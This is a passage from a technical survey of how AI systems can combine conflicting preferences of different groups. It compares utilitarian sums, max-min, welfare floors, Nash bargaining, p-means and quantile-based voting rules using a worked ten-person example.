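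Their remedy is to share learned features between groups, as *LoRe* does between individuals. This raised the scores to 0.73 and 0.69. The test suited the method because both groups valued short reviews. On school mathematics problems, where both groups valued correct answers, sharing features helped when the minority made up 10% or less of the total, but separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%.

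The theory is less convincing than the experiments. The guarantee on how much data the method needs relies on a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy is most spread out. The lemma can't be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off but leaves every ideal policy the same.

The max-min policy also can't have a higher average than the utilitarian one, and in the ten-person example it lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.6. The size of the drop depends on whether a good compromise exists. Without answer c, the best max-min policy would be a coin flip between a and b, with an average of 0.5. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be too conservative and propose a mixture, $(1-\chi)$ times the average loss plus $\chi$ times the worst group's loss. If the mixture is applied to returns in the ten-person example,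 the best policy is a when $\chi$ is below 1/7 and c when it is above, with no gradual shift between them.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers another family of compromises, generalised Gini welfare, which ranks people from worst off to best off and never gives a better-off person more weight than a worse-off one. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives max-min. Maximising this welfare is also a linear programme. It has exponentially many constraints, because people could be ranked in any order, but the ellipsoid method can still solve it efficiently.

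### Welfare floors

A developer can also guarantee everyone a minimum and maximise the sum subject to that guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues develop this idea, which they call harm-bounded alignment:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\ge b_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Each floor $b_i$ adds a linear constraint, so the problem is still a linear programme. Its solution also maximises a weighted sum of returns in which person $i$ has weight $w_i+\eta_i$. The extra weight $\eta_i$ is never negative, and it is zero for anyone whose return is above their floor, so the floors give more weight to people who would otherwise fall below them.

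In the ten-person example with population weights 0.7 and 0.3, the policy always answers a if there is no floor on N's return. If N's return must be at least 0.3, the policy answers a half the time and c half the time, giving returns of 0.8 for M and 0.3 for N. Along this part of the front, M loses 0.4 for every 0.6 that N gains, so N's weight, $0.3+\eta$, must satisfy $0.6\,(0.3+\eta)=0.4\times0.7$, which gives $\eta=1/6$.

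The extra weight is also the rate at which the weighted total falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor by 0.1 lowers the total by $0.1/6$, or about 0.017. Once the floor passes 0.6, the policy has to start mixing c with b, and the rate jumps to 0.75 per unit. A developer can use these rates to see when raising a guarantee starts to reduce the total sharply.

The new weights alone don't determine the policy. With weights of 0.7 and 0.467, answers a and c both score 0.7, so an optimiser given only the weights might choose a and leave N with nothing. As with max-min, the developer has to impose the floor directly or add a penalty that removes the tie.

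Setting the floor is a separate decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who measure welfare relative to a coin flip, suggest several options:

- A floor of zero guarantees that nobody is worse off than under the coin flip.
- A floor at the welfare people would get from a randomly chosen person's ideal model guarantees that nobody prefers this lottery.
- A floor can cap each person's loss at a fixed share of the most they could have gained.
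- A floor at the max-min value keeps the policy among the max-min solutions, and the sum then selects a Pareto-optimal one.

The last option doesn't always give the same result as leximin. With group L present, the max-min value is 0.5, and maximising the sum while keeping every group at or above that value gives M 0.67 and N 0.5, because M is larger. Leximin gives M and N 0.6 each.

Floors can also be impossible to meet together. For example, no policy gives both M and N 0.7, so a developer has to check that at least one policy meets all the floors. If one does, it gives everyone the promised minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues confirmed this on chatbot preferences, where higher floors reduced average welfare more. A cap on each person's loss, set as a share of their own best outcome, means the same thing whatever scale their rewards are on. The guarantee therefore doesn't require comparing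 rewards between people, although maximising the sum subject to it still does.

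## What happens when the policy maximises the product of rewards?

In the ten-person example, maximising the sum gives N nothing, while max-min gives the three people in N as much influence as the seven in M. Multiplying the returns leads to a policy between the two. The Nash welfare of a policy is

$$\prod_i\big(J_i(\pi)-z_i\big)^{w_i},$$

where $z_i$ is person $i$'s zero point, the return that counts as no benefit at all, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If each $i$ is a group, its weight can be its share of the population. The same policy maximises $\sum_i w_i\log(J_i(\pi)-z_i)$, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

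Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns, so equal proportional gains count equally. Raising someone's return from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to the sum as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. If anyone stays at their zero point, the product is zero, whatever the others get.

With both zero points at 0, the best policy for the ten people answers a 25% of the time and c 75% of the time. M's return is 0.70 and N's is 0.45. Doubling N's rewards multiplies the product by $2^{0.3}$ for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. If M and N had equal weights, the best policy would always answer c.

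### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect to get if they can cooperate in several ways. He described the situation by the set of utility pairs they could reach, with zero standing for no cooperation. In a survey of later work, Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states his conditions as four axioms:

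- Pareto optimality rules out a coin flip between a and b, since both groups prefer c.
- Symmetry requires equal utilities when the situation looks the same from both sides. It rules out always favouring the first person.
- Scale invariance requires the same choice after we multiply one person's utilities by a positive number. It rules out the sum and max-min, which both changed when we doubled N's rewards.
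- Contraction independence requires the choice to stay the same if some options disappear but the chosen one remains.

The fourth axiom rules out a rival to Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the best return it could have had. If M and N are equal bargainers and all three answers are available, both rules pick c. If the model can no longer give answer b, N's best possible return falls from 1 to 0.6. Nash's rule still picks c, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives M a return of 0.71 and N a return of 0.43. People dispute whether N's claim should weaken when it loses an option that neither rule picked, and Kıbrıs reports that this dispute motivated the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

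Nash proved that only the product satisfies all four axioms. His proof rescales the utilities so that the pair with the highest product is (1, 1). No attainable pair can then add up to more than 2, because a small step towards it from (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. The attainable set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where utilities add up to 2. In that square, Pareto optimality and symmetry allow only (1, 1). The original set is smaller and still contains (1, 1), so contraction independence requires the same choice there.

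Without the symmetry axiom, the remaining axioms allow any set of weights, which Kıbrıs interprets as bargaining power. Population weights depart less from symmetry, because they give M and N different weights but count all ten people equally.

The result still depends on people's attitudes to risk. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the candidate will charge on EU goods. If both sides value the tariff linearly, Nash's rule sets it halfway along the possible range. If the candidate is more averse to risk, the tariff falls to a third of the range. Nash wanted to predict what two skilled bargainers would agree on, and a cautious bargainer may well get a worse deal. It is harder to justify an AI system that gives people less because they are cautious.

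### Computing the policy

Each return is linear in the occupancy measure and the logarithm is concave, so maximising the sum of log returns over the occupancy polytope is a concave programme. Any local maximum is therefore global, and standard solvers can find it. The optimum need not be at a corner of the polytope, which is why the ten-person solution randomises.

The slope of $w_i\log(J_i-z_i)$ is $w_i/(J_i-z_i)$, so near the optimum the objective behaves like a weighted sum in which each group's weight is its population share divided by its return above its zero point $z_i$. In the example, M's weight is $0.7/0.70=1$ and N's is $0.3/0.45\approx0.67$. With these weights, answers a and c tie with a weighted reward of 1. As with welfare floors, an optimiser given only these weights might produce a policy that always answers a, so training has to update the weights as the returns change.

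A KL penalty breaks the tie. The policy that maximises $\sum_i w_i\log(J_i-z_i)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ has the same exponential form as before, with these weights on the rewards. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy gives each answer probability one third, the returns are about 0.72 for M and 0.40 for N.

The weights also imply a fairness property. For any alternative policy $\pi'$, and with zero points at 0,

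$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi^*)}{J_i(\pi^*)}\le 0,$$

so no alternative offers a positive average percentage gain. Switching to c would cost each member of M 14% and gain each member of N 33%, which averages to zero over the ten people. Switching to b would cost M everything and gain N 122%, an average loss of 33%. If no return is negative, it also follows that a group with population share $w$ gets at least $w$ times the highest return it could have had. That guarantees N 0.30, and it gets 0.45.

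### Where is zero?

Multiplying one person's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximises the product, but adding a constant can. If we add 1 to all of N's rewards, the best policy always answers a, which gives N a reward of 0 on the original scale. Any constant above about 0.64 has this effect. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, contrast this with the sum, which is unaffected by added constants but depends on each person's scale. A developer who replaces the sum with the product no longer has to find a common unit, but has to decide where each person's zero lies. As with max-min, comparisons between responses don't provide this information.

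The table shows how the weighted Nash policy changes with the zero points in the ten-person example.

| Zero points | Policy | M's return | N's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for both | 25% a, 75% c | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| −1 for M, 0 for N | always c | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −1.8 or lower for both | always a | 1 | 0 |
| 0.53 for both | 3% a, 97% c | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.65 for M, 0 for N | 74% a, 26% c | 0.90 | 0.16 |

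The zero point can be each person's worst attainable return, as Alamdari and colleagues use when they rescale returns. The chosen policy then doesn't depend on scale or level. But bad options now move the zero point, just as they changed the scale for the sum. Adding answer d, worth −1 to M, gives the second row. Adding garbled text worth −1.8 or less to everyone gives the third row, which is the same policy that maximises the sum. When the zero point is far below the returns at stake, the logarithm is nearly a straight line across those returns, so the product no longer protects anyone.

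Another candidate is the return under the reference policy. This guarantees everybody at least what they had before training, which is reasonable. The fourth row assumes a reference policy that gives each answer a probability of one third. However, a reference policy that already favours one group preserves that advantage. If it gives answer a 60% of the time and answer c the rest, it is on the Pareto front, so no policy benefits both groups and the rule can't improve N's position.

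Nash's own choice was the outcome without an agreement. For a chatbot, this might be what people would get from another product. In the last row, M's members have an alternative worth 0.65 to them and N's have none, and N's return falls from 0.45 to 0.16. That is a plausible prediction about bargaining, because M could walk away. But users of a deployed model usually can't veto it, and giving more to people because they already have better alternatives is a strange principle of fairness.

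### Between the sum and the minimum

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the generalised p-means. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define them for positive returns. With population weights, the definition is

$$W_p(J)=\Big(\sum_i w_iJ_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le1,\ p\neq0.$$

At $p=1$ this welfare function is the weighted average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest return. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to people who are badly off. For every $p$ below 1, moving some return from a better-off person to an equally weighted worse-off one raises welfare, as long as the transfer is too small to swap their positions.

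| $p$ | M's return | N's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (sum) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| minus infinity (max-min) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

This change is gradual, unlike the jump from a to c when we mixed the average with the worst group's return. In other environments a small change in $p$ can lead to a very different policy, so Kim and colleagues compute small sets of policies that include a near-best one for every $p$. Zhong and colleagues point out that, within this family, rescaling one person's rewards leaves the choice unchanged only under Nash welfare, and moving one person's zero point leaves it unchanged only under the sum.

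### Average returns or each episode's rewards?

Everything so far applies the product to expected returns. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) instead applies it to the rewards people receive in each episode, then averages the results over episodes, because a policy can look fair on average while being unfair in every episode. A policy that gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), with a geometric mean of 0.5, but the geometric mean in each episode is 0. A policy that always gives (0.49, 0.49) does slightly worse by the first measure and far better by the second.

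If each answer to the ten people is a separate episode, a and b always give one group zero reward, so only c has a positive product. The best policy is therefore to always answer c, not the 25–75 mixture. Kim and colleagues suggest the episode version when a single run matters most, and the expected version when rewards build up over many runs. The expected version therefore suits a chatbot that talks to the same people every day, while the episode version suits someone who asks one important question.

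The episode version needs memory. Suppose an assistant buys desserts for a household of ten. On Monday, one person at random gets a dessert, and on Tuesday there are desserts for nine. An assistant that remembers Monday leaves out the person who has already had one, so everybody gets exactly one dessert and the geometric mean is 1. An assistant that sees only Tuesday's situation leaves out the right person one time in ten. Otherwise someone gets nothing and the geometric mean is 0, so the average is 0.1. This example adapts an argument by Fan and colleagues. Occupancy measures don't help here because they record how often events happen on average, but not which events happen in the same episode.

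The episode version is also hard to compute. When an agent must hand out indivisible items one at a time, each to one of several people, choosing the best policy is the same as finding the division of the items with the highest Nash welfare. That problem is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case. Fan and colleagues note that the expected version does not have this difficulty.

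The paper's own algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, adapts a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each state, but stores a separate estimate for every person. When it acts, it adds these estimates to what each person has already received and picks the action with the highest welfare. The paper's proof that the estimates converge fails because it requires small changes in the estimates to cause only smaller changes in the next update. If two actions offer two people (1, 4) and (4, 1), both products are 4, so a tiny change can switch the update from one action to the other, which moves each person's estimate by about 3.

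The algorithm still did well in two small simulations. In one, a taxi served several routes and each route counted as one person. The algorithm reached the highest Nash welfare of the methods tested, while a policy that maximised a weighted sum neglected some routes altogether, even with the best fixed weights. In the other, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. When the reward for swords rose to 50, the weighted-sum agent switched to swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent gathered much the same mix as before. Learning slowed as the number of people grew.

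*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* has a theoretical result on the same difficulty. It bounds regret, the total welfare an algorithm loses while it learns, compared with the best policy. For Nash welfare with $n$ people and episodes of $H$ steps, the upper bound grows roughly as $H^{n+1}$ and the lower bound roughly as $(H/2)^n$, so both grow exponentially with $n$. Much of this growth comes from the units, because the product of $n$ returns of up to $H$ can be as large as $H^n$.

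### Learning the rewards from comparisons

Zhong and colleagues study the whole process, from comparisons to a single policy. Each party, a person or a group, supplies $n$ comparisons, and the data record which party made each one. As in *LoRe*, rewards are linear in $d$ features, and the parties' reward functions differ only along $r$ shared directions. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the shared directions and every party's reward function together.
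2. Find the range of reward functions that each party's data leave plausible.
3. Give each policy the lowest Nash welfare that any plausible combination of reward functions allows, and choose the policy with the highest.

The third step is deliberately pessimistic, so that the policy doesn't exploit rewards that look high only because of sparse data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best by no more than a constant times

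$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where $M$ is now the number of parties and $C^*$ is smaller when the comparisons cover the kinds of response that the best policy gives. The middle term is the cost of learning the shared directions, which the parties split. Sharing helps only if there are many more parties than $r^2$, so with eight directions a few dozen parties are too few. The same bound holds for the sum and for max-min, so it gives no reason to prefer one of the three rules on grounds of data.

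The theorem covers only deterministic policies, which in the ten-person example excludes the 25–75 mixture and leaves c as the best choice. It also takes the zero point of the rewards as given. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep all returns positive, and they acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. Any large enough constant satisfies their assumptions, but as the constant grows, the Nash policy approaches the one that maximises the sum. The theorem therefore guarantees little protection for a minority unless the developer has a reason to choose a particular constant.

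Some preferences can't come from any reward function, for example when a party prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' choice probabilities and look for a von Neumann winner, the same kind of unbeaten policy that Nash learning seeks. If each of the ten people is a party, the winner is answer a.

Zhong and colleagues tested the Nash method on simulated data with 24 parties, three prompts and nine responses. It came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately did, while a pooled reward model stayed well short however many comparisons it had. The tests did not involve a language model, and Zhong and colleagues list fine-tuning one as future work. They mention that Bakker and colleagues (2022) used functions from the p-mean family to fine-tune language models to find consensus among people who disagreed.

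### Retraining on selected outputs

Something close to Nash bargaining can also arise without anyone choosing it as an objective. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study models that learn from their own selected outputs. In each round, the model produces a set of candidates. With probability $q$ the first reward function governs the selection, and otherwise the second does. A candidate's chance of selection is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and the model then trains on the selected outputs. With many candidates, the probability of output $x$ changes to

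$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\Big(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{Z_1}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{Z_2}\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the current average of $e^{r_i}$. Dividing by $Z_i$ gives more influence to a preference that the model serves badly, just as dividing by the return does under Nash welfare.

The resemblance is exact if we measure utility by $e^r$ instead of $r$. The bracket is the slope of $q\log Z_1+(1-q)\log Z_2$, and Thomas Cover published a method in 1984 for choosing investments that finds the maximum by multiplying probabilities by this slope. But using $e^r$ exaggerates high rewards and penalises compromise. With $q=0.7$, M's rewards as the first function and N's as the second, the policy in the ten-person example settles on giving answer a 93% of the time, b 7% of the time and c never.

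Falahati and colleagues reach the Nash solution differently. They assume two preferences, each of which favours its own set of outputs and gives much lower rewards to the other's. The model then approaches a mixture with a share $q$ of the first set. They prove that this mixture maximises a weighted Nash product in which each preference's zero point is the reward it gets when the model produces only the other's favoured outputs. The proof compares only mixtures of the two favourites, so it leaves out compromises. For the ten people, the mixture produces output a 70% of the time and output b 30% of the time, which gives M a return of 0.70 and N a return of 0.30. The true weighted Nash policy gives M the same return and N 0.45.

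In their experiments, the retrained models kept less of the minority preference than the theorem predicts. They retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with two preferences for different classes, one of which governed a share $q$ of the selections. They measured variety by entropy, which was 1.10 at $q=0.5$ and 0.79 at $q=0.4$. At $q=0.3$ it was 0.04, about the same as with a single preference, whereas a 70–30 split between two classes would give 0.61. The minority preference therefore had almost no effect on the final images, even though it governed 30% of the selections. The theorem assumes very large candidate sets and a model that learns the selected outputs perfectly, and neither assumption holds in real training.

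## How can people vote over a continuous space of policies?

The sum of returns depends on the units of each person's reward function, Nash welfare depends on its zero point, and max-min depends on both. Voting depends on neither, because a ballot records only which options a person prefers over others.

Familiar voting rules count alternatives, which is a problem when there are infinitely many policies. Under Borda count, for example, an option earns a point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it, and a policy usually has infinitely many others below it. A developer could restrict the vote to deterministic policies, but even a small environment has too many of them to rank, and the restriction would exclude every mixture.

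Alamdari and colleagues rank policies using volume instead of counting. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the occupancy polytope's volume that the person likes no better than that policy. They took the idea from *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, in which Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues study how participants can jointly train one model without pooling their data, and judge each candidate model by how a participant ranks it instead of by its utility.

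### A policy's quantile

Choose a policy uniformly at random from the occupancy polytope $\mathcal{O}$. The distribution function $F_i(v)$ is the probability that person $i$'s return from it is at most $v$:

$$F_i(v)=\frac{\text{vol}\big(\{\omega\in\mathcal{O}:\ \sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)R_i(s,a)\le v\}\big)}{\text{vol}(\mathcal{O})}.$$

The quantile of a policy $\pi$ for person $i$ is $F_i(J_i(\pi))$. It is 0 for the person's worst policy and 1 for the best, and a quantile of 0.8 means the person likes the policy at least as much as 80% of all policies. Doubling the person's rewards doubles the return of every policy, so the quantile stays the same.

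In the ten-person example, the polytope is the triangle of all mixtures of a, b and c. For someone in M, the policies with a return of exactly 0.6 form a straight line from corner c to the point on the opposite side that mixes 60% a with 40% b. This line cuts off 60% of the triangle on the side of b. The policies with a return below some smaller $v$ form a smaller triangle of the same shape in the corner at b, and its area grows with the square of $v$. The same reasoning works from the corner at a, so

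$$F(v)=\begin{cases}v^2/0.6 & \text{if } v\le0.6,\\[2pt] 1-(1-v)^2/0.4 & \text{if } v\ge0.6.\end{cases}$$

N's members have the same function, because they value b as M values a. Always answering c has a quantile of 0.6 for everybody.

The density $f_i$, the slope of $F_i$, is proportional to the size of the slice of the polytope where the return equals $v$. In the example the slices are line segments, and the longest is the one through c. Every such density has a single peak, which may be flat, because the polytope is convex. Convexity means that the slice halfway between two parallel slices contains the midpoint of every line joining a point in one to a point in the other. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that these midpoints fill a region at least as large as the smaller slice, so the slices can't shrink and then grow again as $v$ increases. $F_i$ is therefore S-shaped, curving upwards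 until the mode, the return with the highest density, and flattening after it.

### Estimating the shares

Larger environments require estimating the volume. Computing the volume of a polytope exactly is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. *Gaussian Cooling and O\*(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (2014) notes that deterministic algorithms can fail badly even at approximating a body's volume if they can only test whether points lie inside it. Randomised algorithms can approximate it well. One that Dyer, Frieze and Kannan published in 1991 starts with a ball inside the body and enlarges it in stages until it fills the body, using points sampled by a random walk to estimate how much the volume grows at each stage.

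Estimating a polytope's volume takes polynomial time, but the number of steps grows quickly with the dimension. According to *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (2020), a polytope with $m$ inequalities in $n$ dimensions requires about $mn^4/\varepsilon^2$ steps for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, without fast matrix multiplication. The environment that Alamdari and colleagues used for their simulations has 243 states and 6 actions, so $m$ is 1,458 and $n$ is 1,215. Estimating a single volume with a 10% error would take around $3\times10^{17}$ steps, not counting the factors the formula omits.

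Alamdari and colleagues therefore estimated $F_i$ by sampling. Since $F_i$ is a ratio of volumes, it is approximately the fraction of randomly drawn policies that give person $i$ a return of at most $v$. They drew 500,000 policies and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each person's returns. This took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes, and every voting rule then ran in under ten minutes for ten people.

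A policy's quantile depends on how the developer draws the random policies, though. In the example of the radio with two stations, the policy that switches station every hour gives the first person a return of 2/3. If we draw policies uniformly from the occupancy polytope, one third of them are no better for that person than this one. If we instead draw the switching probability at each station uniformly between 0 and 1, one quarter are. Alamdari and colleagues describe their samples only as random policies.

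So the vote needs an agreed distribution over the alternatives. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit for votes on written statements, of which there are also infinitely many. It weights statements by a probability distribution, such as the output of a language model, and requires that voters find this distribution broadly acceptable. In one example, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, so the insult's small weight reflects how marginal it is. A similar approach would suit a chatbot whose polytope is too large to sample. A response's quantile for a person could be the share of the reference policy's responses that the person likes no more than that response. But this would rank single responses rather than whole policies.

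### Plurality, approval and Borda

With quantiles, three ordinary voting rules carry over to policies:

- **Plurality** chooses the policy that is optimal for the most people. Each person votes for a policy only if its quantile is 1.
- **α-approval** chooses the policy with the most approvals, where person $i$ approves if $F_i(J_i(\pi))\ge\alpha$. Plurality is the case $\alpha=1$. (Alamdari and colleagues describe the approved policies as a person's top $\alpha$ fraction, but their formula means the top $1-\alpha$, so 0.9-approval is more demanding than 0.6-approval.)
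- **Borda count** chooses the policy with the highest total quantile, $\sum_iF_i(J_i(\pi))$.

The table applies them to the ten people.

| Policy | Quantile for M | Quantile for N | Plurality votes | 0.6-approvals | 0.9-approvals | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always a | 1 | 0 | **7** | 7 | **7** | **7.0** |
| Half a, half c | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 | 7 | **7** | 6.75 |
| Always c | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | **10** | 0 | 6.0 |
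| Always b | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

At $\alpha=0.6$, a person approves any policy that gives them a return of at least 0.6. Always answering c is the only policy that does this for both groups, so it wins with all ten approvals. At any higher threshold, no policy satisfies both groups, and M decides the outcome. For $\alpha=0.9$, the required return is 0.8, and a policy that gives M this much can give N at most 0.3.

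An answer's Borda count is its average number of approvals over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Answer c has ten approvals at thresholds up to 0.6 and none above that, so its average is 6. Answer a has seven approvals at every threshold above 0, so it wins with an average of 7.

Pooled RLHF also ranks responses by a Borda score, but it compares responses instead of policies. Among the three answers, c wins half of its comparisons, while its quantile among all policies is 0.6 because those policies include mixtures. Whether someone prefers c to a mixture of a and b depends on how good c is relative to both, which a ranking of the three answers alone doesn't show. If c were worth 0.8 to everyone, its quantile would rise to 0.8 and Borda over policies would pick it, 8.0 to 7.0, whereas pooled training on consistent comparisons would still pick a.

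### When is it hard to find the winner?

A linear programme can find the policy that is best for one person, or a policy that satisfies a given list of people. Choosing which people to satisfy is much harder.

For plurality, Alamdari and colleagues prove this with a problem about networks. An independent set is a group of points in a network with no two joined by a line, and finding the largest one is a known hard problem. Their construction turns any network into an environment with one person for each point and one state for each line. Each state has two actions, one for each end of the line, and each action gives a reward of 1 to the person at that end. A policy is optimal for someone only if it always takes the action that rewards them in the states for their lines. No policy can do this for two people joined by a line, so the people for whom a policy is optimal form an independent set.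 Conversely, for any independent set, some policy is optimal for everyone in it. The winning policy's vote count is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

A known result about independent sets then implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy with at least $1/n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ of the winner's votes, for any fixed $\epsilon>0$. With 10,000 people and a small $\epsilon$, that fraction is a little over 1%. The theorem is about the worst case as $n$ grows, so algorithms may still perform well on particular problems.

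Finding the policy with the most approvals is also NP-hard when the approval threshold is high. The proof uses MAX-2SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy as many "this or that" conditions as possible. Each variable becomes a state, with one action for true and one for false, and the system visits all states equally often whichever actions are chosen. Each condition becomes three people, one for each way to satisfy it: both parts true, only the first, or only the second. Each person cares about two states and wants a particular action in each.

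A person's return, up to scale, is the sum of two probabilities. Under a random policy, both are uniform between 0 and 1, and their sum exceeds 1.5 with probability 1/8. So anyone who approves at a threshold above 7/8 has a sum above 1.5, which requires both probabilities to exceed 1/2. Setting each variable to its more likely value then satisfies that person's condition. Of the three people attached to a condition, at most one can approve, because any two of them want opposite actions somewhere. The maximum number of approvals therefore equals the maximum number of conditions that can hold together. Here $F_i$ has a simple formula, so the problem is hard because of the choice of whom to satisfy, not because of estimating volumes.

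For any threshold $\alpha$ up to $1/e$, about 0.37, at least one policy has everyone's approval. The proof uses the centroid, the polytope's centre of mass. Grünbaum's inequality implies that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies no better than the centroid lie on one side of such a cut, so the centroid's quantile is at least $1/e$ for everyone. With one prompt and three answers, this lower bound rises to 4/9. In the example, the centroid gives each answer a probability of one third and has a quantile of 0.47 for everyone.

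The centroid doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so this level of approval is a weak recommendation. But it makes the problem easy, because once the algorithm knows the return each person requires, it can use a linear programme to find a policy that meets every requirement. Quantile fairness looks for the highest threshold at which everyone can still approve the same policy, which is 0.6 here. Neither theorem covers thresholds between $1/e$ and 7/8.

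### Solving the problem with integer programmes

A hard problem in theory may still be manageable for ten people or a few hundred. Alamdari and colleagues write approval voting as a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They first rescale everybody's returns to run from 0 to 1 and find the return $F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$ that each person requires. Then they solve

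$$\max_{\omega,a}\ \sum_i a_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_i\,F_i^{-1}(\alpha)\le\sum_{s,a'}\omega(s,a')R_i(s,a'),\quad \omega\in\mathcal{O},\quad a_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a_i$ to 1 counts person $i$'s approval and requires the policy's return to be high enough for that person to approve. If $a_i$ is 0, the return only has to be at least 0, which is always true. The programme has one binary variable per person regardless of the number of states, so commercial solvers can often handle it.

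Many policies may tie for the most approvals. At $\alpha=0.9$, every mixture of a and c in which a has probability at least one half satisfies the ten-person programme. Alamdari and colleagues break ties by maximising the sum of returns, which leads to always answering a and leaves N with 0. Breaking ties in favour of the worst-off would leave N with 0.3. A developer who uses voting to avoid adding up people's rewards may therefore still add them when breaking ties, the step that decides what the minority gets.

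Borda count needs more variables because quantiles are not simply "yes" or "no". The programme divides each person's returns into steps of size $\varepsilon$ and gives each step a variable $a_{i,k}$, which can equal 1 only if the return is at least $k\varepsilon$. It then maximises

$$\sum_i\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\big(F_i(k\varepsilon)-F_i((k-1)\varepsilon)\big).$$

If N's return is 0.3 and the steps are 0.1, the first three variables can be 1, and their terms add up to $F(0.3)=0.15$. With ten people and steps of 0.01, there are a thousand variables. The solution's Borda score is at least as high as the best score any policy gets when returns are rounded down to the nearest step. That score may still be well below the true maximum, because $F_i$ can rise steeply within a single step.

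### When Borda becomes a convex problem

Nobody has shown whether the Borda winner is hard to compute in general. Alamdari and colleagues suspect it is, because a sum of S-shaped curves can have many separate peaks. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) proves that maximising such sums over a convex set is NP-hard. This doesn't settle the question, because the proof can choose the curves freely, whereas here the shape of the polytope determines them. The paper also gives an algorithm that replaces each curve with a concave one lying above it, which yields an upper limit on the best score. The algorithm then tightens this limit by repeatedly dividing the range of possible values. It always finds the optimum eventually, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially.

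The problem is easy if the winning policy gives each person a return at or above their mode. Each $F_i$ is concave in that range, so an algorithm can require $J_i(\pi)\ge\text{mode}(f_i)$ for every person and use standard convex optimisation. As with Nash welfare, it then maximises a concave function over a convex set.

But this requirement also guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare. In the example, everybody's mode is 0.6, and only answer c gives everybody that much. So c wins the restricted problem with a score of 6.0, although the true Borda winner is a, with 7.0. In their simulations, Alamdari and colleagues first checked that some policy gave everyone at least the mode, then replaced each $F_i$ with a concave approximation. They report that Borda tended to produce fair outcomes, though it was not designed to be fair. But they ran this concave version, so the fairness may come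 from the approximation rather than from Borda count.

### Does a scale-free vote protect minorities?

Doubling N's rewards or adding 1 to them changes none of the results in the table. Even so, plurality and Borda give N nothing, and 0.9-approval gives N something only if the tie-break favors N.

Borda still compares people, because it counts a one-percentile step as worth the same to everyone. It also gives the least weight to people near the bottom. Raising N's return from 0 to 0.1 raises the quantile by only 0.017, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.18. Nash welfare instead gives the most weight to the first gains.

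The outcome of the vote also depends on which answers are possible. Suppose we again add the unwanted answer d, worth −1 to M and 0 to N. The polytope becomes a tetrahedron, and the quantile of c rises to 0.92 for M and 0.84 for N, because d makes many of the new mixtures bad. Borda now picks c, 9.0 to 7.0, which helps N. Adding a duplicate of an existing answer also shifts the volumes.

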